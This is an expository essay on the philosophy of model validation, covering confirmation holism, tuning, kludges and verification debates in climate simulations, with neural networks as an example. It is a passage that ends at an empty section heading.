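# Can complex models be validated when no component can be checked in isolation?

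## What it means to check a model part by part

Validating a computer model means finding out whether it is good enough for its intended use. This can be routine for a small model, but philosophers and scientists disagree about how to validate the largest ones, such as the simulations behind climate projections and the neural networks behind chatbots. Some hold that researchers can check a large model piece by piece and build trust in the whole from trust in the parts. Others hold that the parts depend on one another so heavily that researchers can only test the complete model.

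Engineers certify a bridge largely from its parts. They load sample beams and joints in a laboratory until they break, then use well-understood mechanics to calculate how forces will pass through the finished bridge. This works because a beam can be tested on its own and behaves in the bridge much as it did in the test. Could anyone certify a climate model the same way, from separate tests of its clouds and its ocean, or a language model, the kind of neural network that produces text, from tests of its neurons? A "component" is anything inside a model that someone might describe and test separately, such as a cloud scheme, a single neuron or a group of connected neurons.

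### Verification and validation

Engineers check a model in two ways. Verification checks that a program correctly carries out the model its makers intended, and validation checks that the model is good enough for its intended use. Take a program that calculates how long an object needs to fall from a tower, assuming that air resistance does not matter. To verify it, a programmer compares its output with the textbook formula. To validate it, someone has to drop objects from the tower and time them. A stone will land close to the predicted time and a feather will not, so the program is good enough for stones but not for feathers, even though its code is correct.

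In its handbook for people who build models and simulations, NASA (2026) places verification before validation and calls the reverse order "highly risky". If engineers compare an unverified model with measurements and find a mismatch, they may blame the design for what is actually a coding error. If they find a match, they may accept a model that has undiscovered errors. The handbook accompanies NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), a list of 43 requirements that stem partly from the findings of the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

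Both jobs become much easier if the model is modular, meaning it is divided into parts that people can build, change and check largely independently. In *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, the philosopher Johannes Lenhard (2016) describes an ideal in which designers break a big task into modules, separate teams build and validate each module, and someone then combines the validated modules in a controlled way to obtain a validated whole. His example is an annex of his own university, Bielefeld, which builders assembled from containers.

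Practical guidance takes the same approach. NASA tells modellers to test low-level components as they go, and to apply its standard to each sub-model before applying it to the linked model. The NPARC Alliance, whose guidance on checking fluid-flow simulations appears on a NASA website, recommends "building blocks" for something as complicated as an aircraft's air inlet. Experiments on simple shapes come first, and later phases add more complex flows and interactions.

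How well part-by-part checking works depends on how the parts connect. One of NASA's examples is a telescope whose image blurs as its temperature changes. Engineers run a thermal model, pass the temperatures to a structural model that calculates how the frame bends, and pass the bent shape to an optical model. Each model mostly affects only the ones after it, so a specialist can compare the thermal model with thermometer readings and ignore the optics. But in a model of a spacecraft's guidance system, the sensors, control system, actuators and surroundings all feed back into one another, so the inputs to any one sub-model depend on what the others are doing. NASA still asks for tests of the parts of such a model, along with tests of the connections and then of the complete model from end to end. Participants in this debate disagree about whether a model can be tested in any way other than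 whole-system testing, which means judging it only by its outputs on chosen inputs. None of them proposes to skip whole-system testing.

### Two watchmakers

The classic argument for building things out of separable parts is a parable by Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence research. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who each make watches of about 1,000 parts. Tempus adds the parts one by one, and if he puts down an unfinished watch to answer the telephone, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable blocks of ten parts, joins ten blocks into a larger block, and joins ten larger blocks into a watch. When the telephone rings, he loses only the block he is working on.

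Suppose each step has a 1 per cent chance of being interrupted. Tempus needs 1,000 uninterrupted steps in a row, and the probability of that is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.00004. Hora needs runs of only ten steps, and each run succeeds with probability 0.99 to the power of ten, or about 0.90. He has to complete 111 assemblies for every watch (100 small blocks, ten larger ones and the watch itself), but this adds little work.

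Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora. He made a mistake in the last step, and the true figure is about half that. The correction appears in teaching notes for a computer systems course at MIT, Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion of Herbert A. Simon. The Architecture of Complexity*. Let p be the chance of an interruption and S(k) the average number of steps needed to finish an assembly of k parts. To get the last part on, a watchmaker must first assemble the other k − 1 parts and then add one more without interruption. This works with probability 1 − p, so on average he has to go through the whole business 1/(1 − p) times:

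S(k) = (S(k − 1) + 1) / (1 − p)

Starting from S(0) = 0, this gives

S(k) = ((1 − p)^(−k) − 1) / p

With k = 1,000 and p = 0.01, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps on average. Hora needs about 10.6 for each ten-part assembly, or 1,174 for all 111, so Tempus needs roughly 1,970 times as many. The gap is this large because, without stable intermediate stages, the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of parts, k.

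Simon was writing about how complex things come into existence, but the same structure also helps with finding faults. Suppose a finished watch stops because of one bad part. A repairer who can test Hora's blocks separately tests the ten large blocks, then the ten small blocks inside the one that fails, and then the ten parts of the faulty small block. This takes at most thirty tests, while Tempus's watch could require a thousand.

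The saving disappears if the blocks do not stay as Hora left them. If fitting the seventh block meant filing down a gear in the third, he would have to recheck the third every time, and a block that passed on the bench could still fail in the watch. Simon did not think that all systems divide as cleanly as watches. He described a complex system as one with many parts that "interact in a nonsimple way", so that even someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction may struggle to predict what the whole will do. He said such a person can be a "pragmatic holist" while believing that the parts explain everything in principle. Saltzer gives the weather as an example of a large system with no natural hierarchy, and says meteorologists model it hierarchically only because that makes the model tractable.

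### The Duhem problem

More than half a century before Simon, the French physicist Pierre Duhem used a watchmaker to make nearly the opposite point in *Physical Theory and Experiment*. A watchmaker can take a stopped watch apart and examine each piece, but a doctor can't do this to a patient and has to infer where the illness is from symptoms that affect the whole body. Duhem argued that a physicist with a failing theory is in the doctor's position, because no hypothesis in physics yields a prediction by itself. The physicist has to combine it with other laws, assumptions about the circumstances and theories of how the instruments work. If the prediction fails, the physicist learns only that at least one part of the combination is wrong.

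The orbit of Uranus is the standard example, and Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, sets out its logic. In the early nineteenth century astronomers predicted the orbit from Newton's laws of motion and gravity, which can stand as N, together with a set of auxiliary assumptions, A. These included the assumption that no forces other than gravity acted on the planets, and that there were only seven planets. The reasoning then ran:

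If N and A are both true, Uranus will follow path O.
Uranus does not follow path O.
Therefore N is false, or something in A is false.

Logic alone doesn't determine which assumption to give up. The astronomers Adams and Leverrier chose to keep Newton's theory and give up the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune less than a degree from the predicted spot. Leverrier then took the same approach to a similar-looking anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which was shifting about 41 seconds of arc per century faster than predicted. He proposed a planet called Vulcan, close to the Sun, but no such planet existed. This time the fault was in N, and the discrepancy remained until Einstein replaced Newton's theory of gravity in 1915.

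Confirmation holism is the general view that a test always bears on a whole set of assumptions or components, never on one alone. Duhem defended it for physics, and W. V. O. Quine later extended it to all knowledge. Duhem's remedy was to rely on the "good sense" of experienced scientists, who can often tell which assumption is at fault even when logic doesn't settle the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* points out that the Mercury case makes this remedy less reassuring. There are reasons to doubt the strongest version of holism, however. Gillies thinks some hypotheses can be tested alone. If enough observed positions of a planet fail to lie on an ellipse, that counts against Kepler's law that planets move in ellipses, because there are few other assumptions to blame. On this view, the degree of holism varies from case to case.

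When a simulation goes wrong, there are more possible causes to consider. If a climate model produces the wrong rainfall, the fault could be in the physical equations, in the approximations that let a computer solve them, in a badly chosen number or in a typing error. Verification and validation can be read as an attempt to rule out these causes one at a time, beginning with the code, but the attempt does not always succeed. Lenhard describes how the Red Bull Formula 1 team's Renault engine performed very badly in 2014 after a partial software update. The team knew that the software was responsible but could not trace the problem to any particular setting. Lenhard and the philosopher Eric Winsberg had argued in 2010 that climate modelers are in a similar position, and not only in unlucky cases.

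### Inside a climate model and a neural network

A climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into a grid of cells and calculates, at each time step, how air, water and heat move between them. Its dynamical core consists of equations of fluid motion and thermodynamics that few specialists dispute. But many important processes happen on scales smaller than a cell. Clouds, for example, depend on processes at scales from molecules to many kilometres, and no computer can simulate them all. Modellers therefore add parameterizations, which approximate the combined effect of the small processes.

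In a simplified example from Lenhard, modellers represent how air takes up moisture with a formula instead of simulating water molecules. The formula contains an adjustable number, called a parameter, and modellers choose a value that brings the model's results into line with known observations. Adjusting parameters until a model's overall output fits the data is called tuning. A typical cloud scheme has more than two dozen parameters, and most have no clear physical meaning, so modellers cannot measure the right values. They can judge a value only by its effect on the larger model. The 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, likewise stated that parameterizations "have to be understood in the context of their host models". Still, a cloud scheme has a name and a documented purpose, and a modeller can replace it with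 another.

The components of a neural network come with no such description. The basic unit is the artificial neuron, a small calculation. It takes in several numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by a "weight", adds up the results with a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Designers arrange neurons in layers, so that the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. A large language model contains billions of weights, and the designers set none of them by hand. The weights start as random numbers. During training, the network receives a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. A scoring rule penalises it for giving a low probability to the one that came next. The training program then works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the penalty, and adjusts all the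 weights slightly at once. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Later stages of training use other scores, such as human ratings of the answers, but these also measure the output, not individual neurons.

Programmers can verify the code that trains a network and the code that runs it. They cannot verify a neuron in the same sense, because nobody intended that neuron to do anything, so there is no specification to check it against. NASA's advice on the credibility of AI models reflects this difficulty. In its handbook, NASA advises engineers to examine where the training data came from and how the model was built and trained, and to measure performance on data kept apart from training. None of these steps requires testing a component. NASA also warns that users may be unable to inspect a model in detail, and that many "open" models come with their weights but without their training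 data. People can have the weights without knowing what they do, and researchers have to find out by experiment whether training produces parts with describable jobs.

### Three levels of understanding

In *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, a team of philosophers and climate scientists (O’Loughlin, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguish three levels of understanding a model, which they apply to both climate models and neural networks.

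Instrumental understanding is knowing how well a model performs, such as its error rate on a test. Statistical understanding is knowing how its outputs vary with its inputs, well enough to give a reason for trusting it. Component-level understanding is being able to identify the part of the model that causes a given success or failure. Suppose a language model makes mistakes in addition. A user who has marked its answers and knows how often it goes wrong has instrumental understanding. A user who has noticed that the mistakes cluster in sums with long numbers has some statistical understanding. Only someone who can identify the neurons or layers that lose the carried digit has component-level understanding.

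Most of the popular tools for explaining neural networks provide the statistical kind, according to O'Loughlin and colleagues. They describe a study of networks that turn coarse climate data into finer maps, which used a method that measures how strongly the output responds to each input. One network's predictions of temperature near the ground in North America depended most on air temperatures higher up. This makes physical sense and is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show how the network uses those temperatures to reach its answer. The tools also contradict one another. In an interview study that the team cites, 84 per cent of practitioners had come across conflicting explanations in their daily work.

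Component-level understanding is useful mainly because a modeller who has it knows what to repair. O'Loughlin and colleagues do not claim that it is always better than statistical understanding, and a well-established pattern in the outputs can be more useful than knowledge of one small part. They also concede that a climate model's behaviour is not simply the sum of its sub-models' behaviour, and suggest that scientists may need a further kind of understanding, of how the sub-models interact.

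Their definition does not require anyone to test a component in isolation. A mechanic who replaces a car's ignition coil and drives the car again learns something about the old coil without testing it separately. Similarly, a modeller might trace an error to one scheme by replacing it inside the running model, even if the scheme makes no sense outside it. So even if Duhem was right that every test involves the whole, a modeller could still find the faulty part, provided the rest of the model stays much the same when one component changes.

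## The argument that complex simulations can only be confirmed as wholes

Modellers can learn about one component by swapping it and rerunning the model only if the other components behave as before. Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, argue that modellers cannot assume this of a global climate model, because its components have become interdependent. They conclude that such models face a form of confirmation holism, which makes "analytic understanding" of them "either extremely difficult or even impossible".

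A modeller has analytic understanding if she can tell how much each sub-model contributes to the whole model's successes and failures. This is more demanding than component-level understanding, which only requires her to find the part responsible.

Step by step, the argument runs as follows:

1. The modules of a global climate model act on one another while it runs, so its output is not the sum of results that they would produce separately.
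2. Modellers develop each module to suit the modules already in the model, and they add workarounds, or kludges, that improve the performance of that particular whole.
3. Later parts come to depend on earlier ones, kludges included, so modellers adapt new work to the old parts instead of replacing them.
4. Therefore nobody can assess the merits of one module independently of the others.
5. Analytic understanding requires such an assessment of every module.
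6. Therefore analytic understanding of these models is extremely difficult or even impossible.

Lenhard and Winsberg therefore also expect climate science to go on having many models that make different forecasts, a view they call convergence skepticism.

### Fuzzy modules, kludges and entrenchment

A climate model has atmosphere, ocean and land modules, each with its own parameterizations, but these modules exchange results throughout the simulation rather than only at the end. Clouds change how much sunlight reaches the ocean, the ocean warms or cools the air above it, and the air forms new clouds. Lenhard and Winsberg call this modularity "fuzzy", both because of these interactions and because of how modellers build the model. Modellers test a new parameterization inside the model they already have, so the parameterization's design reflects the effects of everything they added earlier.

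When parts of a model interact, it is hard to tell how much each contributes to the model's successes and errors. In an invented example, a model predicts 2.0 degrees of warming. With a new cloud scheme it predicts 2.4, with a new scheme for aerosols (fine airborne particles such as soot) it predicts 2.3, and with both it predicts 3.5. The two schemes together add 1.5 degrees, although on their own they add only 0.4 and 0.3. The cloud scheme's share of the 1.5 depends on the order of installation, since it adds 0.4 degrees if the modeller installs it first and 1.2 if she installs it second.

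In programmers' slang, a "kludge" is a piece of code that works but that nobody can justify on principle. Lenhard, who spells it "kluge", illustrates the idea with a family friend who tied up a broken exhaust pipe with his necktie. According to O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, Lenhard and Winsberg stress that a kludge improves the whole model as it exists at one moment, by the performance measures then in use. It may do harm once the rest of the model changes, and by then its author may have left.

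Entrenchment explains why kludges stay in a model. Lenhard and Winsberg take the idea from the philosopher William Wimsatt, who calls it "generative entrenchment" and applies it to living things as well as to technology. A change to an early stage of an embryo's development tends to do more damage than a change to a late one, because many later stages build on the early one. An engineer can choose almost any width for a railway track at the start, but once there are tunnels, platforms and carriages to fit it, changing the width means changing them too. In the same way, a modeller who finds a doubtful old formula in a climate model may leave it alone because a dozen newer schemes work well only with it.

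Lenhard and Winsberg support the argument with the record of projects that compare climate models from different research centres. The organisers of an early project, the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project, hoped to trace each model's strengths and weaknesses to its sub-models, but in their 1998 review they conceded that the comparison had revealed errors they couldn't explain. According to Lenhard and Winsberg, this goal had almost disappeared from the plans for a later project, and the scientists behind a third, which used simplified conditions, postponed the goal. Lenhard and Winsberg think the failures have a systematic cause, which is the way modellers build climate models. O'Loughlin replies that the difficulty may come from comparing dozens of models at once, not from how any single model is built.

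### How tuning hides errors

In 2018, Lenhard extended the argument from climate models to simulation in general. He claims that modularity tends to erode for reasons inherent in the method, mainly tuning and kludging.

A modeller who tunes one parameter takes the others as given. She judges the new value by something the whole model produces, such as the average cloud cover over the tropics. But every model contains some errors, gaps and bugs. If she picks the value that gives the best overall result, she will often pick one that offsets a mistake elsewhere in the model without knowing it. Lenhard credits the climate scientist Thorsten Mauritsen and colleagues with pointing this out in a 2012 paper on climate model tuning.

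A model with two parts is enough to show how errors can cancel. Suppose the quantity of interest is the sum of a warming effect, whose true value is 3.0, and a cooling effect, whose true value is −1.0. Modellers can measure only the total, which is 2.0. They overestimate the warming at 3.6, so they adjust the cooling to −1.6 to match the measured total.

| | Warming part | Cooling part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
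| Truth | 3.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| Tuned model | 3.6 | −1.6 | 2.0 |
| Tuned model with the cooling part corrected | 3.6 | −1.0 | 2.6 |
| Truth, if the warming effect doubles | 6.0 | −1.0 | 5.0 |
| Tuned model, if the warming effect doubles | 7.2 | −1.6 | 5.6 |

The tuned model exactly matches the measurement that the modellers used to check it, although both of its parts are wrong. If another team replaces the cooling effect with the correct value, the total rises to 2.6, so improving one part makes the whole model less accurate. A manager who looked only at the total would reject the improvement. If conditions change so that the warming effect doubles, the tuned model's errors no longer cancel, and it gives 5.6 when the true total is 5.0.

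This is why the philosophers Jebeile and Barberousse deny that agreement with data is enough to validate a model, since modellers can adjust a model to fit even if it rests on doubtful hypotheses. A case from climate science looks like the third row of the table. *Fixing High-ECS Models* (2022), a conference abstract, discusses models that began to represent clouds more realistically and then gave less plausible values for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. According to the abstract, repairing the cloud schemes may work only because of compensating factors elsewhere in the model.

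The two parts in the table do not interact, since the model just adds them. Tuning can therefore make parts hard to judge even if the modules are not fuzzy. If a is the warming effect and b is the cooling effect, the first measurement shows only that a + b = 2.0, which is true of infinitely many pairs of numbers. A second measurement, made after the warming effect has doubled, would show that 2a + b = 5.0. Subtracting the first equation gives a = 3.0, and so b = −1.0. Data from different conditions can thus separate errors that cancel under one set of conditions, provided the modellers know how the parts combine. Climate modellers, however, have many more than two unknowns, and they cannot double the warming effect on the real Earth to get a second measurement.

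Two compensating errors can also explain why rival models persist. Suppose a second research centre has tuned its own model to a warming effect of 2.5 and a cooling effect of −0.5. The total is again 2.0, so both centres' models fit the past exactly. But when the warming effect doubles, the second model gives 4.5 and the first gives 5.6. The centres can't resolve this difference by exchanging parts, because putting the second centre's cooling scheme into the first centre's model gives a total of 3.1 instead of 2.0.

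Holism is not enough to establish convergence skepticism. It prevents modellers from reaching agreement by picking the best version of each module and combining them, but the models might still converge if new observations ruled out most of them or if several centres adopted the same code. Having many models is also not necessarily a failure. Pacchetti, Jebeile and Thompson (2024), in *For a Pluralism of Climate Modeling Strategies*, think that climate science should spread its funding over more kinds of model than it now does.

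### Why modellers tune anyway

Lenhard argues that scientists could not simulate most of the systems they care about without adjustable parameters, because theory alone is not enough. He therefore does not think that better discipline would make tuning unnecessary. Tuning makes simulation successful, but it also erodes modularity.

Lenhard's most striking case comes from quantum chemistry, where the underlying theory is excellent. The Schrödinger equation governs how electrons behave in a molecule, but solving it takes too much computation for most molecules of interest. In the 1960s physicists developed density functional theory, which replaces the description of every electron with a formula, called a functional, that depends on how densely the electrons fill each region of space. Functionals with few parameters worked for some simple crystals, but their predictions were too inaccurate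 for chemists. The theory became popular in chemistry around 1990, after researchers had built functionals with many adjustable parameters. Lenhard calls it the most widely used theory in scientific practice today. But the more parameters researchers fit, the harder it is to work out why a functional gives the right answers.

Engineers do something similar with gases. The ideal gas equation relates pressure to temperature in the same way for every gas. It is too crude for much of chemical engineering, so engineers use more complicated equations and fit their parameters to each substance.

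This success can make a component harder to replace, as cloud schemes show. A team may need years to develop a scheme based on better physics. Even if the new scheme is better, the model can perform worse with it at first, as it did with the corrected cooling part, because modellers have tuned the old scheme to everything around it.

Lenhard's main example of kludging comes from a laboratory he visited, where chemical engineers were simulating an absorption column, a tall steel structure in which reactions take place under controlled conditions. They built their simulation partly from existing modules, including a commercial package whose code they could not see. People in the field knew the package was badly written, so the engineers altered their own code to make up for its errors. The combined simulation then gave the expected results in known cases, but the alterations had no theoretical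 justification. Repairing the package later would probably break the simulation, and anyone who read the engineers' code without knowing about the package would find parts of it inexplicable.

Lenhard expects the same of meteorologists who study hurricanes. They usually take a general atmospheric model from a trusted centre and add their own modules. Since they seldom know exactly how the centre tuned the model, they build corrections for its unwanted behaviour into their hurricane modules. Lenhard gives few published examples of kludging because, he says, scientists rarely write about a practice they regard as bad. That is plausible, but his evidence for how common kludges are still comes largely from anecdote and from software engineers' accounts of their own trade. Two of these engineers, Brian Foote and Joseph Yoder, call the most common design for large programs the "big ball of mud".

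Lenhard distinguishes this from a weaker kind of holism, in which each module is sound and the trouble starts when they are connected. Suppose an office has a heater that switches on below 21 degrees and an air conditioner that switches on above 20. Each passes its own test, but both run whenever the temperature is between 20 and 21. An engineer who knows that both machines work as designed can look for the fault in how they combine. The modules are still intact, like the blocks in Herbert Simon's watchmaker example. Tuning takes away that starting point, because the value −1.6 for the cooling part would fail any test against the real cooling effect and is "right" only in combination with the mistaken 3.6.

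### The dispute over verification and validation

Modellers verify a program first so that they need not suspect the code if its output later fails to match the world. Winsberg doubts that they can verify complex simulations first, and his argument has started a dispute.

The difficulty begins with how computers solve equations. A computer can't treat time and space as continuous, so modellers replace the original equations with versions that advance in small steps on a grid. They also add devices that the original theory does not contain, such as artificial viscosity, which makes a simulated fluid thicker than the real one so that the calculation can handle shock waves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* quotes Winsberg's conclusion that simulation results are "not automatically reliable".

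According to Winsberg, mathematicians can rarely show that the output of a complex, nonlinear simulation is close to the exact solution of the equations the modellers started from. Modellers therefore look for other reasons to trust the output, comparing it with the few known exact solutions, with other simulations and, above all, with measurements of the world. But a comparison with measurements tests the equations and the method of solving them together. In a climate model, a numerical error could cancel an error in the physics, as the two errors in the table cancelled each other. Winsberg says that modellers sanction their results "all at once", so that in practice they do not carry out verification and validation separately.

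The philosopher Margaret Morrison replied in 2015 that he overstates the case. Past failures of numerical methods do not show that the methods are unsound, she argued, and engineers have a structured sequence of checks that Winsberg makes look like a collection of improvised tricks. One of her examples is the method of manufactured solutions. Suppose a program has to solve the equation du/dt = −u. The programmer picks an answer in advance, say u = t², and adds a term to the equation so that this answer is correct:

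du/dt = −u + (t² + 2t)

She then runs the program on the altered equation and checks whether it returns t². If it doesn't, the code or the numerical method has a fault, which she has found without using any data about the world. Morrison concedes that errors from dividing time and space into steps are much harder to estimate.

Jebeile and Ardourel (2019), in *Verification & Validation of Simulations against Holism*, try to settle the dispute, starting with some of the mathematics that Morrison left out. A numerical method is consistent if the error it makes in a single step shrinks to zero as the steps become smaller. It is stable if its results stay within a fixed bound however many steps it takes. It is convergent if the largest error over the whole run also shrinks to zero, which is what modellers want. For linear equations, the Lax theorem guarantees that a consistent method converges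 exactly when it is stable, so a mathematician can establish convergence without any measurements. This is a good answer to the claim that mathematical arguments for verification are always weak. It helps less with climate models, because the theorem does not cover the nonlinear equations of fluid motion. Convergence also concerns ever smaller steps, while a climate modeller has to use steps large enough for her computer to handle.

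Jebeile and Ardourel put more weight on formal methods, which use logic to prove that a program has some property for every possible input. They give the example of a short program that calculates n to the power of m. It starts with r = 1 and i = m, and then repeatedly multiplies r by n and lowers i by one until i reaches zero. To prove it correct, a computer scientist finds a statement that stays true throughout:

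r × nⁱ = nᵐ

The equation r × nⁱ = nᵐ is true at the start, when r is 1 and i is m. Each round multiplies r by n and removes one factor of n from nⁱ, so the product does not change. When i reaches zero, nⁱ is 1, so r must equal nᵐ. For 2³, the pairs (r, i) are (1, 3), (2, 2), (4, 1) and (8, 0), but the proof covers all whole numbers from zero up without anyone having to try them one by one.

Such proofs have become practical for large programs. The automatic tool Astrée proved that the main flight control software of the Airbus A340, with 132,000 lines of code, contains no errors of the kind that make a program fail while running. An error of that general kind destroyed an Ariane 5 rocket 40 seconds into its flight in 1996, after its software converted a number to a format too small to hold it.

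Jebeile and Ardourel's example from simulation is ADCIRC, an ocean model that the US Army Corps of Engineers uses to study hurricane flooding. It divides sea and land into a mesh of more than a million elements. The engineers John Baugh and Alper Altuntas used a program called Alloy to check whether such meshes are well formed and to examine the rules by which a triangle of land changes from dry to wet. Jebeile and Ardourel take this as evidence that formal methods can work for a complex, nonlinear model. That is true of the parts that Baugh and Altuntas checked, but Alloy searches all cases only up to a size that the user sets. A well-formed mesh also doesn't guarantee that the program calculates the height of the water accurately, which is the harder question that Winsberg's claim was about.

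Jebeile and Ardourel think the two kinds of check can be separated well in some fields but poorly in others, and that Winsberg is right about climate science. In a survey they cite, 21.2 per cent of 283 people who work with simulations reported using formal methods for verification, and 35.8 per cent reported using systematic trial and error. Formal methods were more common in defence, healthcare and business, and where an outside body had to approve the model. Winsberg conceded in 2018 that separate verification is more or less achievable in some engineering, such as simulations used to assure the safety of nuclear weapons stockpiles.

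Pronskikh, in *Computer modeling and simulation*, suggests dividing the work differently, by verifying models of elementary processes and validating the larger simulations built from them. In a simulation of the Tevatron, a particle accelerator at Fermilab, for instance, specialists can check the code for a simple magnet against an exact solution of the laws of electromagnetism. Others then assemble many magnets into a model of the whole machine and compare its magnetic field with measurements. This works well if the elementary models have exact solutions and nobody adjusts them afterwards to improve the final result, but a cloud scheme usually meets neither condition.

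Lenhard objects to separating verification from validation for a different reason than Winsberg does. He argues that a cloud scheme is not fully specified until its parameters have values, and that modellers choose those values by comparing the model's results with the world. So part of validation has to come before verification can begin. Jebeile and Ardourel answer that modellers can fix the values and then carry out both checks again, one after the other. This works for verification, since a programmer can confirm that the code correctly adds 3.6 and −1.6. But even perfect verification would not show her that both numbers are wrong, so compensating errors in the physics would remain.

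### What "impossible" would require

The premises give good support to the claim that confirming modules separately is "extremely difficult". Because modules interact, testing one by itself doesn't settle how it will behave in the model. Because modellers tune, a module can look better or worse than it is. Entrenchment makes both problems hard to undo. But interaction, tuning and entrenchment all come in degrees, as Lenhard says holism does. He also doesn't think modularity has to decline, and accepts that programmers can prevent this by continually reorganising their code. O'Loughlin adds that climate modellers sometimes rewrite large parts of their code.

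To conclude that checking modules separately is impossible, Lenhard and Winsberg would have to show that no experiment could separate the modules' contributions. This is hard to believe of a computer model, because a modeller can do things that Duhem's physicist could not. A modeller can rerun a climate model with its old cloud scheme and keep everything else the same, whereas an astronomer could not remove Neptune to see how Uranus would move without it. In the earlier example with clouds and aerosols, four runs show that the cloud scheme alone adds 0.4 degrees, the aerosol scheme alone adds 0.3, and their interaction adds another 0.8. But with two versions of each of n schemes there are 2ⁿ combinations, which is more than a million for 20 schemes. No climate centre could run them all, though it might learn most of what it needs from a well-chosen few.

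A defender of the argument could reply that even the four runs do not reveal the cloud scheme's own share of the 1.5 degrees, because 0.8 degrees belongs to both schemes. One convention from game theory divides it by averaging over the two orders of installation, which gives 0.8 degrees to the clouds and 0.7 to the aerosols, but another convention would give other numbers. If analytic understanding requires one true share for each part, then it is impossible whenever parts interact, even in a model with two lines of code, and kludges, entrenchment and complexity are not the reason. O'Loughlin makes a related complaint, that a holist could use this reply to dismiss any diagnosis, and that Lenhard and Winsberg would then have had no reason to look at the record of model comparisons.

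Even when modellers have tested a module inside the whole model, scientists can sometimes assess it independently, using evidence that does not come from the model's output. Laboratory measurements of how droplets form, for example, bear on a cloud scheme whichever model uses it. Lloyd (2022), a philosopher of science, counts independent support for aspects of a model as a kind of confirmation separate from the fit between the model's results and the data. Such support is stronger for the general form of a scheme than for parameters that have no physical meaning and that nobody can measure. Lehtinen (2015), in *Allocating confirmation with derivational robustness*, adds that scientists can sometimes show which assumptions a result depends on. If a result survives changes to the doubtful assumptions, the evidence for the well-supported ones supports the result more strongly, although Lehtinen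 warns that this does not always work.

Lenhard has since described a "pragmatic" understanding that modellers may have in place of an analytic one, though he admits it is weaker. In his part of *Philosophical Perspectives on Earth System Modeling* (2020), by Gramelsberger, Lenhard and Parker, he compares modellers to chess players, who understand an opponent when they can anticipate the next move. People who work with a complex model for years learn which adjustments produce which behaviour, even if they can't derive that behaviour from the equations. This skill may be enough to keep a model in line with known data. But a modeller could use it to keep the tuned model in the table at 2.0 for years, and the model would still give 5.6 when the right answer was 5.0.

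## How far climate modellers have traced errors to components

The World Climate Research Programme started the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP) in 1989. It is the earliest of the model comparisons that Lenhard and Winsberg cite. *An Overview of the Results of the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP)* (Gates, Boyle and colleagues, 1998) reports that thirty-one groups, from almost every centre with a global atmosphere model, simulated the years 1979 to 1988. They all used the observed sea-surface temperatures and sea ice, with the same values for sunlight and carbon dioxide, and submitted their results in a standard format. A few groups also repeated their runs from different starting conditions, and the resulting differences in sea-level pressure were too small to explain why the models disagreed about it.

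They also cite two later projects. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) compares models that include an ocean, and the Aqua-Planet Experiment simplified the task by simulating an Earth covered entirely by water. They say scientists in all three projects largely postponed or dropped the goal of tracing errors to sub-models.

### What happened when groups revised their models

Ten of the AMIP groups later repeated the experiment with newer versions of their models. Most had changed how their models handled clouds or convection (the rising of warm, moist air) to correct a particular error. Gates and colleagues compared the new versions with the old and found that, across the Northern Hemisphere, only the error in total cloud cover had fallen significantly. Rainfall errors had grown in some regions, and several models simulated rainfall less well than before. Gates and colleagues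 concluded that a model's errors are probably "a unique complexion of interacting inadequacies".

Anyone who accepted the holist argument would have expected this, but the comparison is weak evidence about any single model. It mostly reports averages over ten models, some of which had changed only slightly, and an average cannot show whether any one group correctly identified the fault in its own code.

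### Too many differences at once

One of O'Loughlin's three objections to Lenhard and Winsberg's use of this record is that they contradict themselves by admitting that scientists tracked down some of the errors. This objection works against the claim that nobody can ever say where a model's failures come from, which is how O'Loughlin and some other philosophers read them. It is weaker against their published wording, "extremely difficult or even impossible", which allows for some successes. Another objection is that "analytic understanding" is too obscure to apply, because they never describe a case that would count as having it.

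Finally, he objects that comparisons of many models are the wrong evidence for a claim about how modellers build each one. Even if every group understood its own model perfectly, the groups together might not be able to explain why 31 models disagreed.

O'Loughlin thinks the comparisons themselves caused much of the difficulty. At a 1978 conference on climate models in Washington, Stephen Schneider proposed a "first law of climate modeling", that anyone who wants to understand cause and effect should change no more than one thing in a model at a time. James Hansen and colleagues at NASA worked this way when they turned their Model I into Model II, and in 1983 they reported how individual changes to the physics had altered the results.

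AMIP could not follow Schneider's rule. Its models differed in their grids, their cloud schemes and much else, and nobody had planned the differences. If two models differ in ten components, any one of the ten or any combination of them could explain why one model is rainier, which makes 1,023 possible explanations. Choosing between them was hard because no single scientist knows everything about how a large model works, and usually only the group that tuned a model knows the details of the tuning. Observations were sometimes too sparse to test a suspected cause, and averaging the results was easier than explaining them once they were all in the same format.

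O'Loughlin does not claim to have proved his explanation of why diagnosis was hard, and he says the record also fits Lenhard and Winsberg's. A comparison published in 1989 gives his explanation some support, because it included a few closely related models from the same institutions, and its authors could analyse the differences between those models in more detail.

Large comparisons have become more informative since then. By October 2020, scientists had results from 45 models in the latest round of CMIP, and many predicted more warming than their predecessors. Mark Zelinka, a climate scientist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, says researchers found the root causes relatively quickly because the centres had agreed on experiments, inputs and output formats. According to *Fixing High-ECS Models*, the likely cause in many models was the new, more realistic treatment of clouds. So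 comparing dozens of models can identify the physical process responsible, even if the models differ in many other ways, but finding the code responsible usually takes experiments on a single model.

### Clouds and the missing ocean heat

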